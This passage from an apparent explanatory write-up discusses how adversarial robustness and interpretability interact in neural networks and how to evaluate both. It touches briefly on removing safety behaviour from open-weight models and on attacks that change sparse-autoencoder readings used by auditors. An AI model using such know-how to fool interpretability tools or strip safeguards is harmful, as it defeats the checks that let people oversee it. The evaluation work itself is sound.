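Some AI safety researchers think robustness and interpretability research support each other. Methods that improve one often improve the other. Interpretability tools can guide the search for attacks, as in the bracket task, and successful attacks show what a network relies on. Both kinds of research may also uncover harmful behaviour that ordinary tests rarely trigger.

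Gorton and Lewis agree that robustness and interpretability are closely aligned, but argue that both may limit a network's capacity. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger sparse one. If superposition is also the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, robust networks have to give up this advantage, a tradeoff they call fundamental and unavoidable. The extra computing that weight-sparse models need fits their argument. But a network with an easy task may have unused capacity, and adversarial training can then even add features. Elimadi leaves open whether developers could make neurons clearer by deliberately removing non-robust features without losing representations that the network needs.

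The case for redundancy is strongest when a network may lose units, which neither position covers in much detail. If a network has to keep working when part of its hardware fails, some duplication is worth having even if it makes ablation studies slower and less reliable. The same applies to safety behaviour that someone might try to remove from a model whose weights are public.

Developers can sometimes put the redundancy outside the network, for example by running three copies of an interpretable network on separate hardware and taking the majority answer. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together about 0.03% of the time. This triples the computation but leaves each copy as easy to interpret as before. It does not protect against adversarial inputs, because identical copies make the same mistakes.

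### What to measure before choosing

A developer first has to decide which failures matter, since a design that resists small changes to pixels may do nothing against fog or a failed chip. The developer then trains a standard model for comparison, using the same data and either the same size or the same computing budget. The two models should also match on clean accuracy and on how far they score the right answer above the others, and the developer should report any difference that can't be removed.

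Tests of adversarial robustness should assume the attacker knows the whole design, including any SAE in the model, and should include at least one attack that needs no gradients. Running the attack for longer shows whether the protection only slows it down. Corruption tests should report both the total errors and the extra errors that corruption causes. To test robustness to lost units, the developer should remove components in groups and test the model again after each removal.

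The interpretability test should match the job people will do. An auditor who has to predict a model's behaviour should make predictions about new inputs, and an engineer who has to repair a circuit should try the repair. If the job depends on an SAE, the developer should compare it with one whose directions are nearly random, retrain it from several starting points to see which features persist, and test whether attacks can change its readings. The developer should also try a simple alternative, such as the plain penalty that did almost as well for CLIP, before attributing any gain in robustness to interpretable features.
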